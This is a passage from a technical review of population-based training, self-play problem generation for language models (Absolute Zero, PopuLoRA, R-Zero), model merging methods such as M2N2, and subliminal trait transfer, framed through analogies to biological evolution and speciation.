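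Balduzzi and colleagues proposed assigning the roles based on game results. Their algorithm finds the Nash mixture of the current population and trains each member of that mixture only against the members it beats or ties with. In rock–paper–scissors, rock trains against scissors and becomes a better rock. If it trained against paper, it would become more like scissors, and the three types would grow more alike. In two games about dividing limited resources, this method produced stronger populations than self-play and two other ways of choosing opponents. In one of the games, however, self-play slightly outperformed those other two when the researchers counted all the agents it had produced during training, so keeping old agents helped even without specialized niches.

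### Leagues since AlphaStar

Recent systems often keep the varied opponents but let only one learner change. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a racing agent faces past versions of itself, drawn from about 55 saved copies, 75% of the time. The rest of the time it faces a fixed league of 20, four of which ignore opponents and drive the fastest lap they can. In *Elo-Evolve* (2026), a language model with 7 billion weights competes against three other models. The researchers generate and store those models' answers before training, so the learner's reward depends on opponents that cannot respond to it.

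*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) trains several language models through duels. On mathematics problems, about 41% of duels ended in a draw and no model dominated. Four ways of choosing opponents gave accuracies from 0.861 to 0.878, compared with 0.857 for a model trained alone. The gains are small and the runs differed in length, so the ranking of the four is uncertain. The variety of words in the models' answers did not collapse, but RePPO's experiment with writing styles showed that this is weak evidence of varied methods.

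Training with varied partners doesn't always help. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), cooperative agents trained with a rotating set of teammates that used different designs and learning methods. They did not work significantly better with unfamiliar teammates than agents given ordinary independent training. Unlike AlphaStar's exploiters, whose whole purpose is to find an agent's weaknesses, teammates have no reason to look for them.

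### Digital Red Queen: more opponents, less variety between runs

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game. The programs, called warriors, share one simulated computer memory and try to make each other crash. A warrior's fitness depends on which opponents are still running. For example, if one of two warriors destroys the other halfway through a battle, the winner gets 1.5 units of fitness and the loser gets 0.5.

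Each round produces one new warrior that must do well against all earlier winners. GPT-4.1 mini writes and modifies candidate programs. The MAP-Elites algorithm sorts them by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best in each category. The categories protect unusual candidates from competition with the rest, and merging them into one hurt performance. But only the winner of each round joins the list of opponents.

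The researchers evolved separate warriors, each against a single human-written program. Together these specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of 294 human programs, but a single specialist did so against only 27.9% on average. When the researchers instead ran many rounds against a growing list of past winners, the champions became steadily better against human programs they had never faced. Runs that kept the last ten champions as opponents also had 77% fewer cycles than runs that kept only the latest.

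Kumar and colleagues started 96 independent runs from different human programs and compared their champions. The champions' behaviour, measured by their results against a set of human programs, became more similar across runs, while their source code stayed about as varied. They compare this convergence to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The trend toward similar behaviour was weak and appeared only when they combined many runs. Part of it may also come from the measure, since warriors that beat nearly everyone have similar results however they fight.

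A growing list of opponents can therefore reduce variety. Each new warrior has to compete against all the earlier ones, which rewards generalists but does not reward being different from the champions of other runs. By contrast, the S cells in Ara-2 needed to do well only at the part of the day when L did badly. Kumar and colleagues describe their method as a single line of descent, because earlier warriors never change in response to later ones. They suggest letting many warriors evolve at once in a shared ecosystem, so that older lineages could adapt to newer ones.

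## Language models that set each other problems

In StarCraft II, a learner's task gets harder whenever its opponents improve. A list of mathematics problems stays the same as a model improves, and someone has to write it. Researchers have therefore tried to bring self-play to language models by having them either play games or write the problems they train on.

### One model in both roles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a model on problems that it wrote itself. In their system, Absolute Zero Reasoner, each problem consists of a small Python program, an input and the resulting output, with one part missing. The model has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. The system runs the code to check both the problems and the answers.

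Zhao and colleagues trained a single model both to write problems and to solve them. The model received more reward for writing problems it seldom solved, but none for writing problems it always or never solved. They gave it one program to start from, which returned its input unchanged. Training raised the average programming score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its average mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had not trained on any mathematics problems.

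Training the proposer helped less than one might expect. In a test with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, training only the solver lowered the overall score from 46.8% to 45.4%. The score fell further, to 43.8%, when the researchers stopped showing the proposer a changing sample of its earlier problems, meant to encourage new ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two roles may interfere with each other because they share weights.

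In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5% after it trained on these games alone. The model kept winning only 51% to 52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier, so the two stayed about equally strong. Another model, trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less.

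Liu and colleagues use one set of weights for both sides of each game, but they keep a separate running average of rewards for each side and compare each new reward with that side's average. Without this separation, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

Sharing weights between games did little harm to performance. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model trained on all three games had an average win rate of 59.5% across six games, compared with 52.9% for the best single-game specialist. The tic-tac-toe and negotiation specialists did better than the shared model at their own games, but the poker specialist did worse.

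### Four teachers and four students

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) replaced Absolute Zero's single model with a population of four teachers that write problems and four students that solve them. All eight are separate adapters on the same frozen model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and train together for 200 steps.

At each step, the algorithm pairs every teacher with a student, favouring pairs of about equal strength. It chooses the pairs by prioritized fictitious self-play, which AlphaStar's league also used, and measures strength with TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates a player's skill from match results and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. Each teacher then writes 72 problems, 24 of each Absolute Zero type. The algorithm runs the programs and rejects any that fail or give different outputs when run again. The student attempts each remaining problem eight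 times, and the algorithm updates all the adapters.

Every ten steps, the algorithm replaces the weakest quarter of each group, one teacher and one student. It ranks adapters by a cautious estimate of their skill, so losing and having few recorded matches both lower an adapter's rank. Each replacement is a child of one or two highly ranked adapters. Some children are mutated copies of one parent, made for example by adding random noise to about a third of its parts. Others are crossovers of two parents, made for example by taking each part from one parent or the other at random.

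Standard PBT varies the copies' training settings, but PopuLoRA gives every adapter the same settings and changes the weights instead. In a separate test, children made by PopuLoRA's eight methods caught up with their parents within 10 to 20 steps, so a new child may still be behind at the next ranking.

### The reward for a hard problem

A teacher's reward is 1 minus the student's solve rate, but 0 if the student never solves the problem, so the teacher gets no reward for setting impossible problems. If the student solves a problem in 2 of 8 attempts, the teacher gets 0.75. The teacher gets −1 for an invalid problem.

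With only eight attempts, a very hard problem often earns nothing even if the student could solve it eventually. If the student has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt, the teacher's average reward is

1 − p − (1 − p)⁸

where the last term is the chance that all eight attempts fail. The average reward is 0.29 when p is 5%, 0.50 when p is 50% and 0.10 when p is 90%. It peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26%. The most rewarding problem is therefore one that the student solves about a quarter of the time, and it becomes less rewarding as the student learns.

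Absolute Zero's proposer earns its reward by the same formula. The difference is that its student is the same set of weights.

### Easy problems and an arms race

For comparison, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained one adapter as both proposer and solver. Its solve rate rose until it was nearly perfect, at which point it received almost no reward for the problems it proposed. Yet it did not start proposing harder ones. Its programs became simpler on all four measures the researchers tracked, including number of lines and depth of nesting, and its responses shrank to about 250 tokens.

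Creus Castanyer and colleagues explain this as self-calibration, in which the model settles on problems it can reliably write in valid form and reliably solve. The penalty for invalid problems may contribute. A trivial valid problem earns 0, while a problem of ideal difficulty earns 0.65 on average when valid. If more than about 39% of attempts to write the ideal problem fail, attempting it earns less on average than writing the trivial one. The solver also earns a reward for every easy success, and its updates change the weights that write the problems. A separate teacher faces the same penalty, but its adapter only has to learn to write problems.

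Throughout training, solve rates in the population repeatedly fell as teachers found harder problems, then rose as students caught up. The programs grew more complex on all four measures, and responses lengthened to about 1,000 tokens. A system's solve rate on problems it writes for itself is a poor measure of progress, because it rises both when the solver improves and when the problems get easier.

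Some of the evidence exaggerates the difference between the single adapter and the population. To illustrate the single adapter's problems at step 100, the researchers chose the most trivial valid one, a program that only multiplies a number by three. They also report that the population's problems covered a wider range of program structures, but four teachers write four times as many problems as one, and the researchers estimated the single adapter's coverage by a different method.

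A single model does not always drift in this way. Zhao and colleagues' models with 7 and 14 billion weights kept improving beyond 200 steps on the kinds of tasks they trained on, and their responses grew longer. Their training updated all the weights instead of an adapter and used a learning rate fifty times lower. Either difference could have affected the result.

### Scores on outside tests

*PopuLoRA* reports different results for the same comparison in its main text and its appendix. In the table, the appendix figures for the population are averages over its teachers and students.

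| Accuracy (%) | Single adapter, main text | Population, main text | Single adapter, appendix | Population, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 76.8 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 17.3 | 27.0 | 16.5 | 27.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 59.4 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 69.9 |
| Average of mathematics tests | 34.1 | 38.2 | 37.1 | 39.4 |

The population leads by about 10 points on LiveCodeBench in both versions. Its lead in mathematics is much less secure, falling from 4.1 points in the main text to 2.3 in the appendix.

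The main text reports that the population did better on every benchmark, but in the appendix the single adapter did better on two of the ten. One was the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, where the single adapter scored 8.3% and the population averaged 5.8%. The main text gives the population's average on that test as 11.7%, which conflicts with the appendix, where the best of the eight adapters scored 10.0%.

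According to the appendix, the population scores about 3 points higher than the single adapter across all ten benchmarks. The standard deviation of the single adapter's overall score is 3.2 points, so of these results, only the one on LiveCodeBench shows a large and clear advantage.

### One pair or many

The improvement could come from having a population or from giving the teacher and the student separate weights. To find out which, Creus Castanyer and colleagues also trained one teacher with one student, and eight teachers with eight students. The table shows the students' scores from the appendix.

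| Accuracy (%) | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 | Mathematics average | Average of all ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter in both roles | 16.5 | 65.5 | 37.1 | 42.3 |
| One teacher, one student | 17.3 | 73.8 | 40.4 | 45.4 |
| Four teachers, four students | 27.4 | 70.0 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| Eight teachers, eight students (100 steps) | 20.9 | 66.6 | 36.4 | 42.5 |

One pair was enough to avoid the drift to easy problems. Its student did as well overall as the students in the population of eight, and beat their average on seven of the ten benchmarks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mainly from separating the roles. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) also uses a single pair, with one proposer adapter and one solver adapter on a frozen model with 8 billion weights.

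The larger population had stronger oscillations, and its students scored 10 points higher than the lone student on LiveCodeBench. That advantage may be real, but close agreement among the learners is weak evidence for it because, as with PBPT, they can inherit one another's weights. It is hard to judge the effect of population size from the largest population's results, since its adapters had only half as much training.

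The comparison also changes two things at once. A student in the larger population gets problems from several teachers, and the algorithm replaces weak adapters with the children of strong ones. To find out which change matters, researchers would need to train eight adapters that set one another problems but never copy or combine weights.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave each adapter in the population of eight the same computing budget as the single adapter, so the population received eight times as many updates in total. Because the adapters shared the frozen model, training the population took only 80 hours, compared with 61 for the single adapter on the same eight GPUs. They didn't test whether a single adapter could have made better use of the extra training.

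The closest comparison is with the original Absolute Zero model, which had all its weights trained for 300 steps. Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that their best student matched or beat it on most benchmarks, but a developer would have needed the test results to identify that student. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the original model scored higher than the best of the population's adapters on seven of the nine benchmarks that both papers report. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 31.7%, compared with 27.5% for the best adapter. The two groups may have tested their models differently, but these figures are little evidence that a population outperforms a well-trained single model.

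### When separate roles still fail

Another system, R-Zero, trains a proposer and a solver as separate copies of one model, but its performance still declines. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero's average mathematics score with Qwen3-4B reached 49.1 and then fell to 42.9 by the fifth round of training. The paper's method penalises the proposer for recycling earlier problems and detects problems that test the same skill in different words. With these changes, the score rose every round and reached 52.6.

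*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also improved R-Zero without a population. Restricting the proposer's vocabulary kept its problems more varied and raised an 8-billion-parameter solver's average score by 4.4 points. Both results suggest that varied problems matter more than the number of models writing them.

R-Zero also differs from PopuLoRA in having no outside check on whether an answer is correct. It relies instead on agreement among the solver's answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied this kind of reward in a single model that both wrote and solved Python problems. Each answer's reward was the fraction of answers in its group of 16 that matched it, counting itself. If ten answers agree, each earns 0.625, while a lone answer earns 0.0625 even if it is the only correct one.

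This is positive frequency-dependent selection within one model. The model can converge on a wrong answer and receive the highest possible reward for it.

Pu and colleagues found that filtering the problems mattered more than the choice of reward. Their filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under every combination of rewards they tested, including the reward for agreement. Without it, accuracy fell below 1%, even when the solver's reward came from running the code, because the training set filled up with programs that had no single correct output.

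PopuLoRA's single adapter had a filter of this kind and still drifted to easy problems. Pu and colleagues also found that their stable runs eventually stopped improving, because the proposer could produce only a limited number of new problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a similar plateau in methods that reward problems only by how often the solver succeeds. PopuLoRA's teachers receive the same kind of reward, and 200 steps may be too few to tell whether their arms race would also stall.

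*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, treats testing between groups of models as one possible answer to these failures, but the evidence from PopuLoRA so far covers one base model and one kind of checker, a computer that runs Python. Many tasks have no such checker. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that without one, proposers favour familiar, tidy tasks and neglect rarer ones, such as problems that depend on a subtle metaphor. Adding more teachers would not by itself show whether a student had interpreted the metaphor correctly.

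### Specialists that can still combine

Unlike in standard PBT or AlphaStar's league, learners in PopuLoRA can lose their places because of how they perform against one another.

This could give rare kinds of teachers an advantage. For example, three teachers might write problems about lists while a fourth writes problems about text. The students would get more practice with lists. If they then solved list problems 7 times out of 8 and text problems 4 times out of 8, a list teacher would earn 0.125 per problem and the text teacher 0.5. The text teacher could then rise in the ratings and leave more descendants until the students caught up on text problems.

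The experiments do not show whether this happens. Creus Castanyer and colleagues did not make one kind of teacher rare and check whether it recovered. Teachers also keep learning after they enter the population, so all four could switch to text problems without any lineage replacing another.

The researchers report that the adapters specialised. The adapters' ratings diverged during training, but ratings measure success rather than behaviour. Better evidence is that individual students had more difficulty with some teachers' problems than with others'. Even so, the adapters scored similarly on the outside tests, and the researchers describe them as generally strong reasoners rather than narrow specialists. The reward does not directly favour difference, unlike the reward in the RePPO method of Hedayatian and colleagues.

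The replacement rule also makes it harder for differences to last. With four teachers, the descendants of one founder could fill every place after only three replacements, which could happen within 30 steps. Crossovers can slow this loss by preserving parts of two lineages in one child, but they also mix those lineages.

In a separate test of crossover, the researchers combined adapters that had trained on different types of problem, such as predicting outputs and writing programs from examples. After a little more training, the combined adapter could do both. Adapters can therefore specialise and still recombine, whereas speciation would require recombination to stop. The original adapters had trained for at most 100 steps from the same frozen model, so their weights might still become harder to combine after much longer separation.

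## Model merging as recombination

PopuLoRA sometimes replaces a weak adapter with a child that combines parts of two parents, and the child then trains further. In model merging, a developer computes one new set of weights from those of two or more trained models, without further gradient training. The calculation matches the weights position by position, so the models need the same architecture, and they are usually fine-tuned versions of one base model. The simplest method is averaging, in which a weight that is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4 in the merged model.

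Sexual reproduction also makes one offspring from two parents, but it passes genes on whole. In the population model of *What sets the critical genome length for sympatric speciation?* (2026), for example, an offspring copies each position in its genome from one parent or the other with equal probability.

### Averaging and the loss of variety

Darwin believed in blending inheritance, in which offspring are halfway between their parents. *A century of variance* (Charlesworth and Edwards, 2018) explains that this caused trouble for his theory because selection needs inherited differences, and blending halves their variance every generation if mates pair at random. Charlesworth and Edwards cite the geneticist Ronald Fisher, whose 1930 book on natural selection described how this view of inheritance had hampered Darwin.

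If two parents have independent values x and y, each with variance V, their mean (x + y)/2 has variance (V + V)/4, or V/2, so averaging halves the variance. Suppose a weight is 0 in half of a large population of models and 1 in the other half, so its variance is 0.25. After one round of random pairing and averaging, a quarter of the children have 0, half have 0.5 and a quarter have 1, so the variance is 0.125. After ten rounds it is about 0.0002, and nearly every model has a value close to 0.5.

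If each child instead copies the weight from one parent at random, half of the children still have 0 and half have 1, and the variance stays at 0.25. Chance still reduces the variance in a small population, but with 20 members it takes 13 or 14 generations to halve it, while averaging takes one.

The engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that if offspring blend their parents' traits, a rare favourable variant would lose half its strength at every cross, so selection could never establish it. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies this objection to merging. If only one of four models has learned a useful change, a plain average keeps a quarter of it.

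The analogy is loose because merging averages weights rather than traits, and a network's behaviour isn't proportional to its weights. A model halfway between two others may behave like neither of them, and may even do better than both. Models with the same base also resemble each other more than random mates do, so averaging them removes less variance. If the parents' values have correlation r, a fraction (1 + r)/2 of the variance remains instead of half. Finally, merging leaves the parents' files intact, so it removes variety from a population only if the merged models replace their parents.

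### When a merged model beats its parents

Unlike Lenski's bacteria, organisms that reproduce sexually can combine beneficial mutations that arose in different individuals. Biologists call this advantage the Fisher–Muller effect, and merging models can have a similar effect.

Gilestro trained three adapters on a frozen Qwen2.5 model, one for list puzzles, one for string puzzles and one for arithmetic. With a base of 0.5 billion weights, merged models scored 0.65 across the three kinds of task, while the best specialist scored 0.59. With 7 billion weights, the scores were 0.87 and 0.81. On harder tasks, the plain average of the 7-billion-weight specialists only equalled the best of them, at 0.41, because averaging diluted skills that the base model lacked. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one raised the score to 0.50.

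Another experiment followed three lineages of adapters for six generations. Each lineage learned the same six skills, one per generation, in a different order. When the lineages had to merge with one another every generation, they did well at first, but their score then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Lineages that never merged reached 0.80, and lineages that could refuse a harmful merge reached 0.79. The lineages that could refuse scored higher at the start than those that never merged, 0.68 against 0.60, because merging let them share skills early.

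A single model that learned all six skills also reached 0.80, so the three lineages ended no better than one. Replacing the weakest lineage with a copy of the strongest did not change this. The design limited what recombination could add, since every lineage eventually learned every skill. The experiment used only one base model and three random seeds. AI models wrote the code, ran the experiment and drafted the paper under Gilestro's direction, which makes independent replication especially useful.

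### How M2N2 combines two models

*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) introduces Model Merging of Natural Niches (M2N2), an evolutionary algorithm built around merging. M2N2 keeps an archive of models and repeatedly picks two as parents to merge. The child joins the archive if it performs better than the worst model there.

To merge two parent models, M2N2 puts each one's weights in a list, then picks a random split point and a random mixing ratio, w. Before the split point, the child's weights lie a fraction w of the way from parent A's to parent B's. After it, the fraction is 1 − w. M2N2 uses spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

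If w is 0, the child gets everything before the split point from parent A and everything after it from parent B. This is like crossover between chromosomes, which passes on long stretches unchanged. If w is 0.5, the child blends its parents throughout. M2N2 can also produce mixtures between these two extremes.

Earlier merging methods usually fixed in advance where the mixing ratio could change, for example by giving each layer of the network its own ratio. In M2N2, children become parents and are merged again at new split points, so after several generations a model can contain many segments with different mixtures.

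### Sharing the reward for each question

The archive would soon fill with near-copies of its best model if members competed on their total scores. M2N2 uses fitness sharing, which divides the credit for a question among all the models that solve it:

fitness of a model = Σ cⱼ × sⱼ / zⱼ

The sum runs over the questions, where sⱼ is the model's score on question j, zⱼ is the archive's combined score on it, and cⱼ is the total credit available for it, which is 1 when answers are either right or wrong. The full formula adds a tiny constant to zⱼ to avoid dividing by zero.

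Suppose three models solve only question 1 and a fourth solves only question 2. Each question is worth one point, split equally among the models that solve it, so the first three models get a third of a point each and the fourth gets a full point. A plain count of correct answers would score all four equally. The rule resembles the way a fixed reward could be split among a single model's answers, but here the competitors are separate models with their own weights, and they can lose their places in the population.

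Fitness sharing protects a weaker type from being displaced. In a larger example, an archive has 20 members, each mathematics specialist solves the same 100 problems, and each shopping specialist solves the same 60 tasks. If members are ranked by a plain count of problems and tasks solved, the mathematics specialists always win and fill the archive. With fitness sharing, a lone shopping specialist scores 60, while each of the 19 mathematics specialists scores about 5. A lone mathematics specialist scores 100, while each of the 19 shopping specialists scores about 3. Each type therefore recovers when it is rare, and their scores are closest when there are 12 or 13 mathematics specialists.

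The archive's total fitness is the number of questions that at least one member can solve, so another copy of a good model adds nothing. A member also never gains by getting a question wrong, which avoids the flaw in RePPO's exact objective.

A merged model can still reduce the number of specialists. Suppose one solves 80 of the 100 mathematics problems and 50 of the shopping tasks. In an archive with 12 mathematics and 7 shopping specialists, its shared fitness is about 12, while each specialist's is less than 8. If models like it filled 19 of the 20 places and a mathematics specialist filled the other, the specialist's fitness would be 24, because only it could solve the remaining 20 problems. But once merged models can solve everything a specialist can, fitness sharing no longer gives the specialist an advantage.

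### Choosing a partner

M2N2 picks the first parent according to its shared fitness. It then gives every possible partner an attraction score:

attraction of B to A = Σ (cⱼ / zⱼ) × max(sⱼ(B) − sⱼ(A), 0)

B's attraction for A depends only on the questions on which B does better than A, and questions that few models solve count more. If A is one of the three models that solve question 1, the other two have an attraction of 0, and the model that solves question 2 has an attraction of 1.

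Pairing models with different abilities helps a child combine their skills, but it may also use up variety faster. If the partners' weights differ as much as their abilities do, their correlation r is negative and averaging leaves less than half of the variance. M2N2 therefore needs fitness sharing to counteract its mating rule's effect on variety.

### What happened to the archive

Abrantes and colleagues first evolved small networks of 19,210 weights each to recognise handwritten digits, starting from 20 networks with random weights. They tracked coverage and entropy. Coverage is the share of training examples that at least one network labels correctly. Entropy measures how evenly the networks split between right and wrong answers on an example, from 0 when all are right or all are wrong to 1 when half are right.

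Coverage started high because 20 random guessers choosing among ten digits already cover about 88% of the examples. M2N2 soon covered most of the training examples and kept doing so. Its entropy rose sharply, then declined gradually as weak networks dropped out of the population. A plain genetic algorithm, which selects on total score, lost coverage early, and its entropy fell sharply. The fall was worse with crossover, which helped at first but then left the population stuck on an inferior solution.

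More entropy is not always better. *Digital Red Queen* used the MAP-Elites algorithm to keep unusual programs. In this experiment, its entropy kept rising but it never reached high coverage. It sorted networks by their accuracy on odd and even digits, so it also kept networks that were bad at both.

The researchers also weakened the competition directly by raising zⱼ to a power below 1. As the power approaches 0, a model that solves a question gets almost the same credit however many others solve it. Weaker competition sped up early progress but worsened the final results, which is good evidence that frequency dependence mattered on this small task.

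The next experiment merged WizardMath, which solves mathematics problems, with AgentEvol, which carries out tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. Both are language models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B. With an archive of 15, the genetic algorithm converged on a single solution and its entropy approached zero. M2N2 kept high coverage, and its entropy again rose and then gradually fell. CMA-ES, a standard optimiser, searched for one mixing ratio per layer.

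| | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 74.22 | 0.00 | 37.11 |
| AgentEvol | 6.29 | 88.88 | 47.59 |
| M2N2 | 40.16 | 86.81 | 63.49 |
| Genetic algorithm | 32.20 | 87.91 | 60.05 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.72 | 83.57 | 60.14 |
| CMA-ES | 47.19 | 50.93 | 49.06 |

M2N2 has the best average, but its mathematics score is 34 points below that of the specialist, WizardMath. Using WizardMath for mathematics and AgentEvol for shopping would give an average of about 81.6. Merging gives the developer one model to run instead of two, but the merged model is considerably less skilled than the two specialists used together.

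The table does not fully show which parts of M2N2 helped. M2N2's average fell to 61.15 without the movable split point, but only to 63.04 without attraction, a drop within the variation between runs. No version removed fitness sharing alone, so the evidence for its effect on language models comes mainly from the archive's coverage and entropy.

M2N2 replaces lineages, as standard PBT does, and rewards rarity, as RePPO does. Its fitness rule is of a kind that can maintain diversity, but the researchers did not make one type rare and check whether it recovered. The language-model runs had no mutation, because random changes rarely help large models. If both the archive and its merged descendants lose an ability that the two starting models had, the algorithm has no source of new variation to rebuild it.

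### How far apart is too far

Merging needs parents whose average still works. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested when this is the case. They copied an image classifier, trained the two copies on the same images in different random orders, and measured the error of networks along the straight line between the results:

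W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

At α = 0.5, the interpolated network is the plain average of the two networks. The error barrier is the highest error along the line between them minus the mean error of the two ends. When the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, and averaging them adds little error.

When two copies of a network trained separately from the same random starting weights, there was a large barrier between them for all but the smallest network. Networks midway between the copies did no better than guessing, although both copies worked well. The barrier disappeared when the copies shared the first part of training before separating. Sharing about 3% of training was enough for one small network, while a larger one needed 20%.

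In two of the networks, the researchers also trained the late-separating copies for a full run after they separated, and the result hardly changed. The shared early training mattered more than the time spent apart. This helps explain why developers can often merge fine-tuned versions of a language model, which share all of its pretraining.

Some barriers arise only because networks store their hidden units in different orders. A network's hidden units can swap places, along with their connections, without changing its behaviour. If unit 5 in one network has the same function as unit 9 in another, a plain average of the weights mixes unrelated units. Gilestro matched up the units of two small classifiers trained from different random starts, and the barrier fell from 0.04 to 0.001.

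Matching did not help when two classifiers had learned conflicting labels for the same images, and their barrier stayed at about 0.50. Classifiers that had learned different classes, with no conflict, merged well even after 6.4 times the original training. Each had forgotten the other's classes and scored about 0.50, but averaging them produced a model that scored 0.955.

The same contrast appeared in language models. When two specialists had learned opposite conventions for an ambiguous request to sort a list, the merged model did worse than either. Specialists with unrelated skills merged better after longer training. Across 39 pairs, the share of questions on which the parents disagreed predicted the damage from merging, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The distance between the parents' weights had no detectable relation to the damage. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on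 Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) similarly finds that failed merges are associated with incompatible internal representations, and hardly at all with conflicts between individual weights.

Researchers still disagree about the role of divergence and about whether mergeability belongs to a single model or to a pair. Abrantes and colleagues say that merging becomes impractical when extensive, divergent training has moved fine-tuned models far from their base. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, find that mergeability depends on the partner's task and on the merging method. *Will it Merge?* (2026) reports that some fine-tuned models stay stable with any partner, and links this to knowledge already in the base model. If the method matters as much as Zhou and colleagues argue, two models may look like separate species under one merging method but not under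 another.

### Traits that pass through data

Models can also inherit traits from one another without merging. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that the student can acquire the teacher's traits even when the outputs contain no mention of them, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers prompt a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They keep only the responses made up entirely of numbers and separators, and train a student model on them. The student sometimes becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

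Cloud and colleagues failed to get this result with independently initialised models. Their mathematical explanation is that if teacher and student start with the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's own earlier change. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is necessary.

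Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found otherwise. They trained many students on number sequences and counted those whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student. For the students counted, the last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal.

| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
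|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared origin makes the effect much stronger in this test, but transfer also occurs without it. Some preferences passed between Pythia and OLMo, whose weights cannot be averaged because their architectures differ. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, instead of from sampled numbers, teacher-student pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

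It is still unclear how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of an adapter, and that it often depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. Tang and colleagues did observe it when they trained all the weights, but they mostly studied small models without instruction training. Some of their strongest transfers between different models came after long training that also damaged the students' language ability.

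This second route limits the comparison with species. Two models that cannot merge can still learn from each other's outputs, deliberately or otherwise, whereas horses and donkeys have no common way to exchange genes once mating fails.

### What would count as speciation

Abrantes and colleagues propose defining a species of models as a group whose members merge with one another but not with outsiders. They expect selection to keep models compatible when they evolve together, because a model with no suitable partner would leave no working offspring and eventually disappear. They also suggest that adding a compatibility measure to the attraction score could let several species evolve side by side, but they tested neither idea.

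The first idea raises a problem for the second, because the first model to become incompatible with the rest has no partner to merge with. A new species therefore requires several models to change together, or compatible intermediates along the way. M2N2's current attraction score doesn't solve this problem, because it favors partners with different strengths without measuring whether they can merge.

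One failed merge therefore isn't enough to show speciation. Biologists often model a population as a network, linking any two members that can breed with each other. *Speciation by local adaptation and isolation by distance in extended environments* (2025) points out that two members too different to breed can still belong to one species if intermediates connect them. Similarly, if model A merges with B and B merges with C, a skill can pass from A to C through B even if A and C cannot merge, so the three would still form one species.

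A convincing case would begin with models that can all merge and end with at least two groups whose members can merge within their own group but not across groups. No chain of intermediate models, each able to merge with the next, should still link the groups. The barrier should remain after researchers match up the models' hidden units and try other merging methods. Both groups should also persist and keep producing useful merged models, so a single model that can't merge with any other would not count.

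Gilestro's conflicting classifiers do not meet this standard. Gilestro trained them on opposite labels and tested pairs, not groups that kept merging among themselves. Gilestro also looked for incompatibility that arose without imposed conflict and found none. In the six-generation experiment, lineages allowed to refuse merges eventually refused all of them, but a rule that stopped merging after the second generation gave almost the same scores. The refusals alone therefore do not establish that separate species had formed.

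A biological hybrid can also be healthy but sterile, like a mule, whereas a developer can always average a merged model's weights again. Two groups of models would therefore count as separate species only if merging them produced poorly performing models, and someone would have to set the threshold for poor performance. Distillation between the groups would also have to stop, because it could still mix their inherited material.

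### Specialists that return to one model

A developer who wants one model with many skills can copy a base model, train each copy for a different skill, and then merge or distil the specialists into a single model. Because each specialist has its own weights, training one skill doesn't interfere with the others, at least until the specialists are combined.

Distillation can dilute a skill much as averaging weights does. Suppose one of four specialists uses a rare method in 2% of its answers, and the others never use it. If a new model trains on an equal mixture of their answers, the method appears in 0.5% of the training data, or an average of 0.5 examples per 100 answers. The average would be the same if one specialist, chosen at random, were the only teacher, so using four teachers hasn't protected the method.

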